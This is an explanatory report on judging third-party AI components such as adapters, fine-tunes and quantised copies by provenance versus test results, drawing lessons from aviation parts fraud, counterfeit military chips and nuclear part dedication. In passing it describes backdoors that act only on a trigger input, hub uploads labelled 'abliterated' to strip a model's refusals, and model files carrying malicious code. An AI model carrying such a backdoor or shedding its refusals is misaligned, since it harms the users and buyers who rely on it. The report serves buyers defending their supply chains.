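# Provenance versus performance testing for third-party model components and fine-tunes

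## What is being bought, and what counts as evidence about it?

Few organisations that use artificial intelligence build all of it themselves. A bank or a software start-up will usually take a language model that another company trained, add a modification that a third party posted online, and perhaps train the result further on examples from another source. The model, the modification and the examples are all *components*, meaning things made by outside parties that go into an AI system. Many components are free, but in this report "buyer" means anyone who uses one and is accountable for the result.

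Buyers in older trades know that a part's documented origin and its test results can lead to different conclusions about whether to trust it. For example, a bolt with perfect papers may have a crack in it, while an excellent bolt may come from an unknown foundry.

### The components

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A *base model* is a general model from which people make more specialised ones. A *fine-tune* is a base model that somebody has trained further on new data, and it is normally a complete set of weights as large as the original.

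An *adapter* does a similar job with far fewer numbers. It is a small set of added weights that changes a base model's behaviour and that its maker can distribute separately. In the most common design, low-rank adaptation, a large table of weights W stays unchanged, the adapter supplies two thin tables B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. This makes adapters cheap to produce and quick to download, but each works only on the base model it was made for. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, list the link between adapter and base among several dependencies that no existing software tool tracks or enforces.

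A *quantised copy* stores a model's weights at lower precision so that the model fits on smaller machines. A model with 27 billion weights takes about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 14 at 4 bits. The copy may behave almost exactly like the original, but comparing the two files byte for byte can't show this, because rounding changes nearly every number. A *dataset* is a collection of examples for training or testing a model. A *hosted copy* is a model that an outside company runs on its own computers and customers use over the internet, without ever holding the weights.

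Buyers mostly download weights, adapters and datasets from a public website called a *hub*. They can also use a hosted model through a paid account. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a report from the British firm Plexal and GCSCC, a cyber-security centre at Oxford, points out that hosted models are the simplest to adopt but the least transparent. Customers may know little or nothing about how the provider built the model, what data went into it or when updates arrive.

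Hugging Face runs the largest hub. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a 2025 study of its download records, calls it the primary global platform for models with published weights. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public models on 28 October 2026. A great many are modified versions of models from a few families. Constellation Research, quoting the hub's own August 2026 report, counts 151,448 models derived from Qwen, a family published by the Chinese company Alibaba, with another 180 to 210 added each day. That rate roughly matches the total of more than 170,000 by the end of November reported in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the hub's autumn report.

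Alibaba said that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice the hub's count for the same month (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*), though its figure may include other platforms. The hub's information about *lineage*, the chain of earlier models and datasets from which a model descends, is also uncertain because it relies on tags that uploaders supply. One Hugging Face listing from August 2026 names as its parent a two-bit copy from a different account, so a reader has to go through that account's page to find the original model. If an uploader omits the tag, the lineage can't be traced this way.

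The person offering a model may not be the one who trained it. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a second-hand summary of the hub's August report, reports that Qwen itself published 54 of the 28,531 conversions of its models into GGUF, a file format popular for running quantised models on ordinary computers. In late October, the hub's public listing similarly showed 117,000 downloads for the Chinese company DeepSeek's own upload of its V4.1 Flash model and 1.38 million for a quantised copy that another account had posted. Download counters are crude, and how they work may explain part of this difference. Other accounts offered versions labelled "uncensored" and "abliterated", which indicates that someone has tried to remove the model's refusals. The uploader may not even be a person. 凤凰网 reports that clients identifying themselves as AI agents created about one in seven of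 the hub's new repositories in September 2026.

### Two kinds of evidence

*Provenance evidence* is a record of where a component came from, who made it, from what and how. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's approach to such records and distinguishes signed provenance from a *bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of the parts in a product. Signed provenance also covers how the product was put together, and it makes later tampering with the record detectable. Aviation's nearest equivalent is the release certificate, the form an approved organisation uses to certify a part.

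*Performance evidence* consists of test results showing that a component meets a *specification*, which is a written, checkable statement of what the component must and must not do. Until a buyer has written down what the job requires, it is hard to say what a high score on a public language model benchmark is evidence of.

Chaudhuri and colleagues say in a footnote that the quality of a model's behaviour is a matter for another paper. That is sensible for engineers guarding a supply chain, but a buyer has to assess both provenance and performance, and the two overlap in at least one place. A supplier's test results help the buyer only if the supplier tested the same file that the buyer downloaded. The buyer therefore needs some provenance evidence before relying on anyone else's performance evidence.

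In practice, buyers often have little of either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Anyone who builds on one of those models lacks that recipe too, however carefully they document their own work. At the workshop behind the Plexal and GCSCC report, 78% of participants reported that their organisations had only limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chains. The accompanying survey had 18 respondents, so the percentage is a rough indication at most.

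### Six claims about one adapter

Suppose a firm selling kitchen appliances receives 2,000 customer emails a day and wants software to sort them into five queues: orders, refunds, faults, complaints and everything else. It already runs an open base model on its own server, and on a public hub it finds an adapter for that model, posted by an account nobody at the firm has heard of. According to the description, the author trained the adapter on 60,000 real customer emails after removing the names, and it picks the right queue 96% of the time. The firm writes a specification that requires the adapter to put at least 95% of English emails in the right queue and to output nothing except the name of a queue. Before connecting the adapter to live mail, the firm might want evidence for any of six claims.

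1. The file is the one the maker released, and did not come from an impostor with a similar account name.
2. Nobody has altered the file since its release.
3. It descends from the stated models and data: this base model, those 60,000 emails, and nothing undeclared.
4. The maker used the stated process, including the step that took out the names.
5. The adapter does what the specification says.
6. It does nothing harmful that the specification leaves out.

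Provenance and performance evidence differ greatly in how much they bear on these. Two provenance tools come up throughout the subject. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and in practice it changes if any byte of the file changes. A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a secret key.

| Claim | Provenance evidence | Performance evidence |
|---|---|---|
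| The maker released this file | Direct: signature, or a hash from the maker | Very weak: an impostor's file can score as well |
| Nobody has altered it | Direct: matching hash | Weak: a small change can leave scores intact |
| It descends from the stated models and data | Direct, if the records are honest and complete | Indirect: it may behave like its supposed parent |
| The maker used the stated process | Direct, if a trustworthy party recorded the process | Very weak: different processes can give similar scores |
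| It meets the specification | Indirect: the maker's track record | Direct, for inputs like those in the test |
| It does no harm outside the specification | Indirect: fewer people could have planted something | Partial: only harms that somebody thought to test for |

A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but it is often mistaken for evidence of how the file was made. For much conventional software, a sceptic can check the file's origin by rebuilding the program from its source code and seeing whether the same file comes out. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that developers cannot reproduce trained models bit for bit in this way, so checking a model's hash does not show whether the recorded training procedure produced it. The email firm could confirm that its adapter is byte for byte the one the stranger uploaded without learning anything about the 60,000 emails.

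Provenance also matters in its own right, not only as a way to predict behaviour. If the stranger took those emails from a former employer without permission, the adapter may sort accurately and still involve the firm in a privacy dispute. No accuracy test would reveal that problem.

With a hosted copy, the first two claims change their meaning because the customer has no file to hash. The customer wants to know whether the model served today is the same one that was served last month. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, whose accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months on one widely cited test. Users could not switch back to the earlier version and had no public list of changes. A customer who had tested the service at the start of that period would have had valid performance evidence about a version that was no longer on offer.

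### Why a network is harder to judge than a bolt or a program

An engineer who buys a bolt cares about a fairly short list of properties, such as its dimensions, its hardness and the load at which it breaks, and instruments can measure all of them. The engineer can use physics to infer much of what lies between the measurements. For example, if a sound bolt holds 50 kilonewtons, the engineer knows without a separate test that it will hold 40.

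Testing a program doesn't give this assurance, because one unusual input can crash software that has handled a million others. But people can read a program's instructions. Cesarano and Monperrus base their analysis on the difference between components that can be understood by reading them and those that can't. Scripts and configuration files state their logic explicitly, so a reviewer can infer their behaviour from the contents. The behaviour of weights, adapters, merged models and quantised copies is encoded in learned numbers, and inspection alone does not reveal it. If the email firm opens the adapter file, it will find tables of decimals and no readable rule for refunds. Researchers can recover some of what particular networks compute, but not yet a complete account that a buyer could check line by line against a specification.

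The contrast slightly overstates how easy ordinary software is to inspect. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that determining for certain whether a program ever executes a vulnerable piece of code is often undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can settle every case. They also describe how Log4j, a common logging library with a severe flaw, sat as many as twelve layers down in other programs' dependencies. Reading code is slow and fallible, but a reviewer who finds a suspicious line can point to it, argue about it and delete it, which someone examining a suspicious set of weights can seldom do.

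Part of the danger in a model file is ordinary malware. In February 2024, researchers disclosed that about a hundred models on Hugging Face carried malicious code that would run on any machine that loaded them. Standard security tools can look for such code, but an adapter that contains only numbers can pass all their scans and still misbehave.

The other difficulty is the specification. If customers used only 10,000 different words, there would be 10 to the power of 800 possible 200-word emails. Nearly all would be gibberish, but there would still be far too many sensible ones to test, and good behaviour on one email does not guarantee good behaviour on another that differs by a word. Somebody could exploit this deliberately by planting a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Testing can also miss failures that nobody planted. The firm's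 specification covers English emails but does not mention Polish ones. It sets an overall rate of 95%, which the adapter could meet while misplacing every email that reports an electric shock, if such emails are rare.

The firm can improve its specification up to a point. It can demand a separate pass mark for safety complaints. It can also reduce what it needs to specify by having its own software accept only the five queue names and discard any other output. The model then cannot insult a customer or disclose an address, and the worst it can do is choose the wrong queue. But these protections depend on how the firm uses the adapter. If a manager later decides that the same model and adapter should also draft replies, the specification will no longer fit the job, even though the component has not changed.

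## Why does aviation demand papers for every part?

An airline can't filter out a turbine blade's failures the way the kitchen-appliance firm can have its software discard odd output from the adapter. Aviation authorities therefore require documented origin, and a mechanic may not fit a part without valid papers even if it looks new and every measurement is correct. Few trades rely so heavily on provenance evidence. Aviation has also had to deal with people who forge it, including one who did so for four and a half years before anybody noticed.

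### The release certificate

The main document is the authorised release certificate. In the United States this is Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Form 8130-3, and in Europe it is European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) Form 1.

1. An aviation authority approves the part's design and approves a company to produce it.
2. The company makes the part under a quality system that the authority has also approved.
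3. Before shipping, an authorised inspector checks the part, fills in the certificate and signs it.
4. The certificate travels with the part, and the company keeps a copy.
5. The buyer compares the certificate with the part on arrival, and can ask the company whether it issued that certificate.

The FAA's Order 8130.21J, in force since November 2025, allows only FAA inspectors, people to whom the FAA has delegated the task, and approved manufacturers with suitable release procedures to sign the form for a new part. A repair shop with the right approval may issue the same form after working on a part, as the FAA (2025) explains in its circular on maintenance records. Dealers can't certify parts merely because they own them, and normally pass on the manufacturer's certificate.

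The form has a tracking number, the issuer's name and address, and the part's description, part number and quantity. It gives a serial number where the rules require one and records whether the part is new or used. In the signature section, the inspector ticks a box to certify that the part matches its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. The certificate therefore records both the part's origin and the outcome of an inspection. It does not authorise installation on a particular engine, which remains the installer's decision.

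A buyer can check a certificate because the issuer keeps a copy. A forger can reproduce a logo, a signature and a plausible tracking number, but can't easily slip a matching copy into the manufacturer's files. Suppose a dealer offers an airline 200 bolts with a certificate numbered 4471. The airline writes to the manufacturer, using an address from its own records rather than the certificate, and asks what was released under that number. If the manufacturer finds no such form, or finds one for 50 washers, something is wrong. Comparing a model file's hash with the one its maker published works in much the same way. Either check works only if the buyer carries it out and reaches the real maker.

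Bulk shipments complicate the paperwork because the FAA's order lets any owner split a shipment, copy the certificate and record how many parts went with each copy. A buyer at the end of a chain of dealers may therefore legitimately hold 40 bolts and a photocopy of a certificate for 10,000.

The order also covers parts that have good test results but no history. An applicant may show that such a part conforms to its approved design, but the part still can't receive a Form 8130-3 without evidence that it came from approved production. Such evidence includes an earlier release certificate, shipping documents, a manufacturer's certificate of conformance and the markings that the rules require on some parts. In terms of the email firm's six claims, the FAA will not accept proof that a component meets its specification in place of proof of who made it.

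### What inspection can't recover

One reason for this strictness is fatigue. Metal under a repeated load develops tiny cracks long before it breaks, so a used turbine disc may look like a new one with most of its life already gone. Engineers have a rough method of estimating how much has gone, known as Miner's rule, which adds up the share that each type of use consumes:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

Here n is the number of flights of one type that the part has made, N is the number of such flights that would wear it out, and failure is likely when D gets close to 1. Suppose a part would survive 20,000 ordinary flights, or 10,000 from hot, high airports where the engine has to work harder. After 8,000 ordinary flights and 3,000 demanding ones, D is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. An inspector may find no crack at that stage, and can get the two flight counts only from the log, not by examining the metal.

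The FAA's rules on records make the same distinction, based on whether a part's history can be reconstructed. For old propellers that entered service before anyone had to keep records for them, the FAA accepts an estimate of total time in service or a count from the last complete overhaul. For life-limited parts, which operators must retire after a set amount of use, it requires the actual record since new.

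Heat treatment is another part of a component's history that is hard to see afterwards. Heating and cooling change the fine structure of a metal, so two bolts of the same alloy and size can differ greatly in strength. A hardness test will catch gross errors, but the most direct way to measure a bolt's strength is to load it until it breaks. Manufacturers therefore destroy a few samples and infer the strength of the rest. This inference is sound only if the rest came from the same metal and went through the same furnace in the same way. The tester learns this from provenance records, and without them it may be unclear which parts a test result applies to.

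This argument is weaker for AI models, because weights do not wear out and a test of one copy holds for every copy with the same hash. But a model's training history is as hard to determine from its weights as a turbine disc's past flights are from the disc itself.

Records also make recall possible. Suppose a manufacturer discovers that one furnace ran too cold for a week in March. With good records, it can list the parts that went through the furnace that week, the customers who bought them and eventually the engines that contain them. Without records, airlines would have to choose between replacing every similar part and replacing none. Testing at the time of purchase can't replace provenance records for this purpose, because the buyer doesn't yet know what to look for. A company that has built on somebody else's base model or dataset would face the same search if someone later found a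 fault in it.

Strict rules also affect the price of parts. Because even a good inspection can't make up for missing papers, a part without the original manufacturer's certificate is harder to sell and worth less. That price gap gives honest firms a reason to look after their records and dishonest ones a reason to forge them.

### AOG Technics

In February 2026, a London court sentenced Jose Zamora, the director of the parts broker AOG Technics, to four years and eight months in prison for fraudulent trading. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Picken* (Picken, 2026) describes how he did it. AOG dealt mainly in parts for the CFM56, an engine that powers Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s and is made by CFM International, a joint venture of GE Aerospace and the French company Safran. Between January 2019 and July 2023, AOG sold 60,234 parts with false certificates to 50 customers for about £6.9 million,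 some 90% of its revenue. Many were nuts, bolts, seals and washers, and the average price was about £115.

An employee in the maintenance division of TAP, the Portuguese airline, emailed Zamora roughly 140 apparently authentic certificates. At first, Zamora altered some of the details on these and sent them out with parts of unknown origin. From April 2020 he made his own certificates, with help from a graphic designer who supplied editable versions of a Safran certificate and the matching fonts. Picken called the results almost indistinguishable from the real thing.

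For customers who wanted more than a certificate, Zamora forged 93 shipping memos that purported to show AOG buying directly from Safran. Customers also received emails from a quality director named David Stevens, who seems never to have existed. A buyer who compared the certificate with the memo would have found that they agreed, because Zamora had forged both. An accreditor had also approved the company. Most of this apparently separate evidence came from one source, and none of it came from the manufacturer.

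TAP, which had become a customer in 2022, exposed the fraud. According to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* (2026), an airline contacted Safran to check the authenticity of a part. In Picken's longer account, the system deserves less credit. From February 2023, TAP and CFM International were discussing the correct configuration of a damper that TAP had bought from the manufacturer. In June, TAP mentioned that it had received the same type of damper from AOG, and sent the details of the certificate. Safran replied that the person whose signature was on it did not work there.

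If Picken is right, the first forgery was discovered during a conversation about something else. The manufacturer then took about two weeks to confirm it, and another week to confirm that other AOG certificates were false. Any customer could have asked Safran the same question at any time since 2019, because the retained copy made checking possible, but keeping a copy didn't ensure that anyone checked.

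AOG's reaction shows why quarantine matters. "David Stevens" wrote that it was imperative for TAP to return the parts so that he and his team could inspect them. TAP kept them, as the procedure requires for a *suspected unapproved part*, the industry's term for a part that may not meet certification requirements. Nobody may put such a part into service, and anyone who finds one reports it to the authorities.

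On 4 August 2023, EASA and the British regulator published notices about AOG. EASA asked owners, maintenance firms and distributors to search their records for anything that had come from the company, directly or indirectly, and to contact the organisation named on each certificate. The Japan Times (2023) reported that EASA had found numerous forged certificates. In each case, the supposed manufacturer had confirmed that it did not produce the certificate or supply the part.

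TAP found AOG parts in 52 engines. American Airlines, which had bought AOG parts only through other suppliers, traced them to 28 engines. The manufacturers also obtained a High Court order compelling AOG to list its sales, buyers and sources. Finding the parts depended on honest companies' genuine purchasing records and, where those were insufficient, on the forger's own records.

The known losses came to £39.3 million, based on information from companies that accounted for only £4.38 million of AOG's sales, so these companies lost about nine times the price of the parts. American Airlines alone put its costs at $29.2 million, including $15.9 million to lease 23 replacement engines and $11.8 million for repair labour and materials. Zamora's lawyer warned that some of the categories might overlap, but the total also leaves out the future business that AOG's victims lost. Even if the total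 is somewhat too high, it is far cheaper to reject a suspect bolt at the warehouse, which costs only the price of the bolt, than to deal with it after installation. American paid about $1 million for each affected engine.

Zamora told the court that he had believed all the parts were airworthy and knew of no safety issues with them. Picken replied that nobody could know whether the parts would have qualified for certificates, were new, or had faults that later inspections would have caught. Without genuine documents from approved inspectors, he said, "it is not possible to confirm whether the parts complied".

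This answer is convincing for a turbine blade, whose past may include thousands of flights. It is less obviously right for a washer, because a laboratory could learn a good deal about whether a washer would work by measuring it and identifying its alloy. But parts from unknown sources may differ from one another, so the laboratory could not safely test a handful and pass the rest. TAP paid about £35 each for its 34,372 parts with forged Safran or GE certificates, and testing every one properly might easily have cost more than buying them again.

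Picken did not have to settle whether the parts were safe. He agreed with the prosecution that the dispute made no difference to the sentence, because the guidelines measure harm by financial loss. Airlines may therefore have spent tens of millions of pounds removing good parts, which a critic could hold against the certificate system. But they had to decide in the summer of 2023, when the parts were already inside engines and there was no way to separate the good from the bad.

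### The titanium of 2024

A year after the AOG case broke, the industry faced false papers for titanium that had passed its tests. Press reports summarised by ch-aviation traced the metal to an unnamed Chinese supplier, from which Turkish Aerospace Industries bought titanium in 2019. The supplier had forged certificates naming Baoji Titanium, a well-known producer, as the source. Some of the metal went into parts for Spirit AeroSystems, which builds fuselages for Boeing and wings for Airbus. An Italian company then noticed that the material looked different from earlier deliveries and that the paperwork seemed wrong, according to ABC News' *FAA investigating how titanium parts with falsified records wound up in Boeing* (2024).

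Spirit ran more than 1,000 tests, which it said were meant to confirm the metal's mechanical and metallurgical properties (company statement quoted in Walsh, *Counterfeit Titanium Found In Boeing And Airbus Jets*, 2024). Boeing said tests indicated the correct alloy, and Airbus reported that tests on parts from the same source showed no threat to the airworthiness of its A220. Spirit still quarantined all the suspect parts and took them out of production, and Boeing removed affected parts from aircraft it had not yet delivered.

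Aircraft already in service kept flying. Officials told the Associated Press that airlines could replace the parts during scheduled maintenance, unless regulators ordered something faster. The test results strongly influenced how urgent the problem was judged to be, but they did not make the parts acceptable for new aircraft. It was reasonable to ask for less evidence for aircraft in service than for those still being built, because grounding a fleet is very expensive and leaving a bracket out of an unfinished fuselage is comparatively cheap.

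The missing records make the 1,000 tests less trustworthy, because a laboratory tests samples and extends the results to other pieces from the same melt. If the certificates are forged, the batch numbers on them are suspect too, and the metal may have come from several melts or mills. The New York Times also reported that a parts supplier had found small holes from corrosion in the material.

Boeing found that the alloy was right, so the supplier may have falsified the documents simply to get the price of titanium from an approved producer, much as Zamora did with his engine parts. If so, the forgery was evidence of a dishonest seller but only weak evidence of bad metal.

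The FAA and EASA both opened inquiries. In June 2024, EASA told Argus that it had no evidence of a safety issue in the fleet and was investigating whether the traceability gap had safety implications (*FAA, EASA probe Boeing, Airbus Ti parts*, 2024). It also promised to look for the root cause, according to *FAA probes suspect titanium supply used in Airbus, Boeing jets* (2024). Neither agency appears to have published final findings.

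The A220 has since had another titanium problem. In June 2026, Canada's aviation authority issued a directive about fasteners in the pylons, the structures that attach the engines to the wings. According to the German news report *Behörde lässt A220-Pylone überprüfen* (2026), the fasteners may be made of an unapproved titanium alloy, and they came with forged material certificates. It is unclear whether this metal is connected to the earlier consignment. Forged papers seem to have accompanied the correct alloy in 2024 but may have accompanied the wrong one in 2026, so a buyer who discovers a forgery still has to test the metal to find out whether it is the right alloy.

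### Reforms and digital certificates

In February 2024, aerospace companies formed the Aviation Supply Chain Integrity Coalition to keep unapproved parts out of engines. Its founders included Airbus, Boeing, GE Aerospace, Safran and three large American airlines. Later that year, the coalition published 13 recommendations. Five were for action within two years and dealt with accrediting sellers, checking documents and tracing parts. JDA Solutions' *ASCIC's SUP fix* (2025) quotes some of the coalition's more specific ideas, such as a shared database that buyers could use to verify the key fields of a certificate, and a voluntary archive of parts' histories back to their manufacture.

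GE Aerospace's *Aviation Coalition Report Shows Progress Implementing Recommendations to Prevent Unapproved Parts* (2025) gives the main survey results from the coalition's September 2025 progress report: 90% of respondents were using suppliers that met voluntary accreditation standards, and 70% had taken steps towards digital certificates or similar tools. Companies were reporting on their own conduct, and the first figure is also less reassuring because AOG had an accreditor's approval. Accreditors have since added more thorough checks of competence to their reviews of records, which should make it harder for a firm with an invented quality director to gain approval.

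GE planned to introduce a tool in its repair shops that checks whether the person who signed a certificate exists, works for the stated company and has authority to sign. It would have stopped the damper certificate that exposed AOG. It might have missed some of the earlier forgeries, which Zamora made from real certificates. If he kept a real inspector's name and changed only the part number, the certificate would have passed.

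A digital signature deals with that weakness. In October 2025, Boeing announced the first shipment of a part with a digital Form 8130-3, a battery sent from its repair centre in Florida to Southwest Airlines in Dallas. According to the announcement, reprinted by JDA Solutions, the file authenticates the signer's identity and protects the document's integrity. Altering a signed certificate invalidates the signature, and a forger can't produce a new one without the signer's secret key. Zamora's phone held a record of a web search about whether a person who edits a PDF can hide the change, which would not have been possible with a properly signed file.

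The greater benefit may be convenience. TAP had to write to the manufacturer and wait for a reply, and few buyers will do that for a bag of washers. Software can check the signature on every certificate as it arrives, at almost no cost. That is a substantial improvement, since the old system broke down largely because customers didn't ask.

Boeing's announcement goes further, describing a verifiable record of the part's authenticity throughout its life. A signature can't guarantee this, because it covers the document and not the battery. Somebody could put a valid certificate in a box with a different part. A serial number engraved on the part makes this harder, but bolts and washers often have none. Files are also easy to copy, and Zamora sometimes used a single certificate for several sales. A dealer with a genuine signed certificate for 500 bolts could send copies to ten customers with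 500 bolts each, and every signature would pass. Catching the dealer would require a central count of how many parts had left the original shipment.

Model weights don't have this gap between the document and the part. The weights are a file, so their maker can sign them directly, and anyone who receives a perfect copy has the same component.

A genuine signature also doesn't guarantee that the certificate is accurate. An approved manufacturer can sign for work it did badly or tests it never ran, as a supplier of rocket aluminium did for years with falsified test results. A bribed employee with signing authority would be more useful to a forger than the TAP employee who sent Zamora his templates. And a certificate describes the part as it was when the inspector saw it, so the signature remains valid even if a warehouse worker later drops the part on a concrete floor.

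Parts already on the shelves came with paper documents. Until airlines stop accepting paper for parts that could have a digital certificate, a forger can avoid the new system by forging paper documents. One aim of the coalition's working groups is to get more companies to use digital certificates, according to Aviation Week's *Working Groups Advance Parts Integrity Work*.

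## What do buyers do when a part's origin cannot be shown?

An airline that can't prove where a bolt came from can usually buy another with proper papers, but the American armed forces often can't replace a microchip this way. They may fly an aircraft for forty years, while manufacturers stop making many chips within a decade, and by then the remaining stock may belong to brokers with few records. Nuclear power stations generally know who made a part, but many manufacturers sell mainly to other industries and have never followed the nuclear rules for controlling and documenting their work.

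American regulators have set out when military contractors and nuclear plants may use testing to make up for a part's missing records. Military contractors mostly test whether the part is genuine, while nuclear plants test whether it will work.

### Counterfeit chips in weapons

In May 2012, the Senate Armed Services Committee reported on its inquiry into counterfeit electronics in military supplies. Its investigators found about 1,800 cases from 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million suspect parts. They traced about a hundred of the cases back through the supply chain, and more than 70% led to China. Suspect memory chips had reached the mission computers of THAAD missile interceptors, and fixing the problem cost about $2.7 million.

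Many counterfeit chips begin as electronic waste. Workers heat old circuit boards until the chips come loose, sand off the markings, coat the surface and print a new part number and date. The buyer may receive a chip that the named company made fifteen years ago for a washing machine, or a cheap version relabelled as one that tolerates the heat inside a missile.

Also in 2012, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, published the results of an undercover test. It set up a fictitious company, joined online trading platforms and bought 16 military-grade parts, none of which was legitimate. For twelve of them, GAO gave real part numbers but asked for rare parts or for manufacturing dates after production had ended. A laboratory judged all twelve to be suspect counterfeits. GAO made up the other four part numbers, and sellers supplied parts for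 those too.

GAO deliberately asked for parts that an honest seller would struggle to supply, so its results do not mean that every chip on such platforms is fake. But a simple provenance check would have exposed the four invented parts without paying a laboratory, because a buyer who asked the supposed manufacturer about the part number would have learned that no such part existed.

### Testing as a last resort

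The Department of Defense now includes a clause in its contracts, *252.246-7008 Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023), that requires contractors to try sources in a fixed order.

1. If the part is still in production or in authorised stock, the contractor buys it from the original manufacturer, from a supplier the manufacturer has authorised, or from a dealer that gets such parts only from those two.
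2. If it is not, the contractor may use a supplier that it has itself identified as trustworthy, following industry standards for preventing counterfeits. The contractor is then responsible for the part's authenticity.
3. If none of these can supply the part, the contractor may buy it elsewhere. It must promptly notify the government in writing, take responsibility for inspecting, testing and authenticating the part, and keep records that the government can ask to see.

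Suppose a radar needs a memory chip that went out of production in 2009. The contractor first looks for leftover stock at authorised distributors, then asks the brokers it has vetted, and only then turns to an unknown seller with 300 chips in a warehouse. The contractor can't go straight to the unknown seller to get a lower price, however many tests it offers to run.

Even when the seller is respectable, the duties to notify and test apply if the contractor can't confirm that a part is new, or that the supplier has kept it apart from used and returned stock. Contractors other than the manufacturer and its authorised suppliers must be able to trace each part to its original manufacturer, and must test any part they can't trace. These rules also cover parts from the government's own inventory, although the government takes responsibility for their authenticity and replaces any that prove counterfeit.

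Testing is also only one of twelve items in the system that large contractors must run. The others listed in the department's *246.870-2 Policy* include training staff, quarantining suspect parts, controlling obsolete parts and regularly checking a database where government and industry share reports of counterfeits.

The second step gives contractors considerable discretion. When the department amended the clause in 2018, contractors asked whether officials would review every supplier they approved. Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2018) states that reviews would be selective. Contractors could keep buying from a supplier unless officials told them to stop, in which case they would get no extra money or time. The agency that manages defence contracts expected its roughly 1,481 reviews and audits a year to cover at most 148 contractors that used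 such suppliers, and to raise problems with at most 15. It assumed 10% in each case, so the numbers describe a planned workload and don't measure how many approved suppliers are unreliable. The main deterrent is that the contractor remains responsible for counterfeits whether or not the government has reviewed the supplier.

### What the laboratory can find

Laboratories usually begin with tests that leave the chip usable. An inspector can use a microscope to see sanding marks, a second layer of coating, or straightened and re-plated legs, and a solvent may wipe off fresh printing. An X-ray shows the size of the silicon chip inside the package and the fine wires that connect it to the legs. If 20 chips supposedly from a single batch have two different wiring layouts, some of them are probably mislabeled.

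Electrical tests show whether the chip works at its rated voltage, speed and temperature. A technician can also dissolve the package with acid and read the maker's marks on the silicon. This test is among the most informative, but it destroys the chip, so the laboratory can sacrifice only a few, as with bolts. A broker can exploit this by mixing counterfeits into a genuine batch. If one chip in 20 is counterfeit and the laboratory opens five, it will miss the counterfeits about three times in four.

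*Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Guin, Huang and colleagues, 2014) sorts counterfeits into seven kinds: recycled, re-marked, overproduced, defective, cloned, tampered with, and sold with forged documents. The tests work best on re-marked chips because sanding and printing leave traces. GAO's laboratory identified its twelve suspect parts largely by finding such traces with electron microscopes and X-ray analysis.

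Overproduced chips are much harder to catch. A factory with a contract to make 10,000 chips may make 11,000 and sell the extra 1,000 privately. These come from the same design and machines as the authorized chips, so a laboratory may be unable to tell them apart. The surplus could show up in the factory's production records, but outside buyers rarely see those. The extra chips may work properly, but the factory may have skipped the final tests that would have rejected defective ones.

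A recycled chip with clean markings is more dangerous. It may pass every electrical test and still fail a year later because, like the used turbine disc, it has already spent part of its life. Ageing slows a chip's transistors slightly, but new chips also vary slightly in speed, which can hide the change. Someone tampering with a chip can also add a circuit that does nothing until it receives a particular signal, which an ordinary functional test is unlikely to send.

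It is hard to say how often counterfeits get through, because the published cases are only those that somebody caught. The Senate's figure of a million parts shows that the problem was large, but not what share of all counterfeits the inspectors had found. The clause's order of sources makes sense given this uncertainty, because an authorised distributor's records cover overproduced and recycled chips as well as badly re-marked ones. A contractor that buys there relies much less on tests with an unknown error rate.

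### Dedicating an ordinary part to a nuclear job

Parts for safety jobs in American nuclear plants normally come from suppliers whose design and manufacturing follow a set of quality rules called Appendix B. There are now fewer such suppliers. As early as 1996, *Guideline on Evaluation and Acceptance of Commercial Grade Digital Equipment*, from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, described suppliers dropping their nuclear quality programmes, high prices for the products that remained, and growing interest in ordinary commercial ones.

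*Commercial-grade dedication* is how a nuclear plant accepts an ordinary part for a safety job. Federal regulation (eCFR, *§ 21.3 Definitions*) requires the process to give reasonable assurance that the part will perform its safety function. The part is then legally equivalent to one made under an Appendix B quality assurance program.

Suppose a plant needs relays that start a cooling pump when the pressure in a pipe falls.

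1. Engineers write down the safety function. Each relay must close within 50 milliseconds of a signal and carry a certain current.
2. They choose the *critical characteristics*, the properties that provide reasonable assurance of that function once somebody has verified them. Here these might be the closing time, the coil voltage, the current the contacts can carry and the alloy they are made of. The colour of the case is not among them.
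3. They decide how to verify each one. They can test the relays after delivery, survey how the supplier controls its work, inspect production at the factory, or study the record of earlier relays from the same maker.
4. If the relays pass, the plant designates them for safety use and keeps records that an auditor can follow. Whoever carried out the dedication must also evaluate and report any defects that come to light later.

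The engineers could measure closing time on every relay. Checking the contact alloy might require cutting a relay open, so for the relays left intact they would want evidence that the supplier doesn't switch metals between batches. Under § 21.3, inspections, tests or analyses after delivery come first, and the other three methods supplement them as necessary. This nearly reverses the military's order, in which a contractor starts with the source and tests only when the source or history is in doubt. The difference is reasonable, since the nuclear buyer mainly worries that a known and honest manufacturer may have worked to a lower standard.

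Honesty is still a concern. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first gave the method conditional approval in 1989, in a letter to plants about detecting counterfeit and fraudulently marketed products. NRC inspectors visited plants in the early 1990s and found weaknesses in how the plants bought and dedicated parts, according to NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Items for Use in Nuclear Power Plants* (2017).

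The same guide, which the NRC has since revised, separates dedication from *qualification*, the demonstration that a design can survive conditions such as an earthquake. A laboratory might qualify a relay by shaking it on a table. The plant must then show that the 200 relays in its warehouse share the properties that let the tested one survive. An AI buyer can check that its copy of a model is the same as the tested one by comparing hashes.

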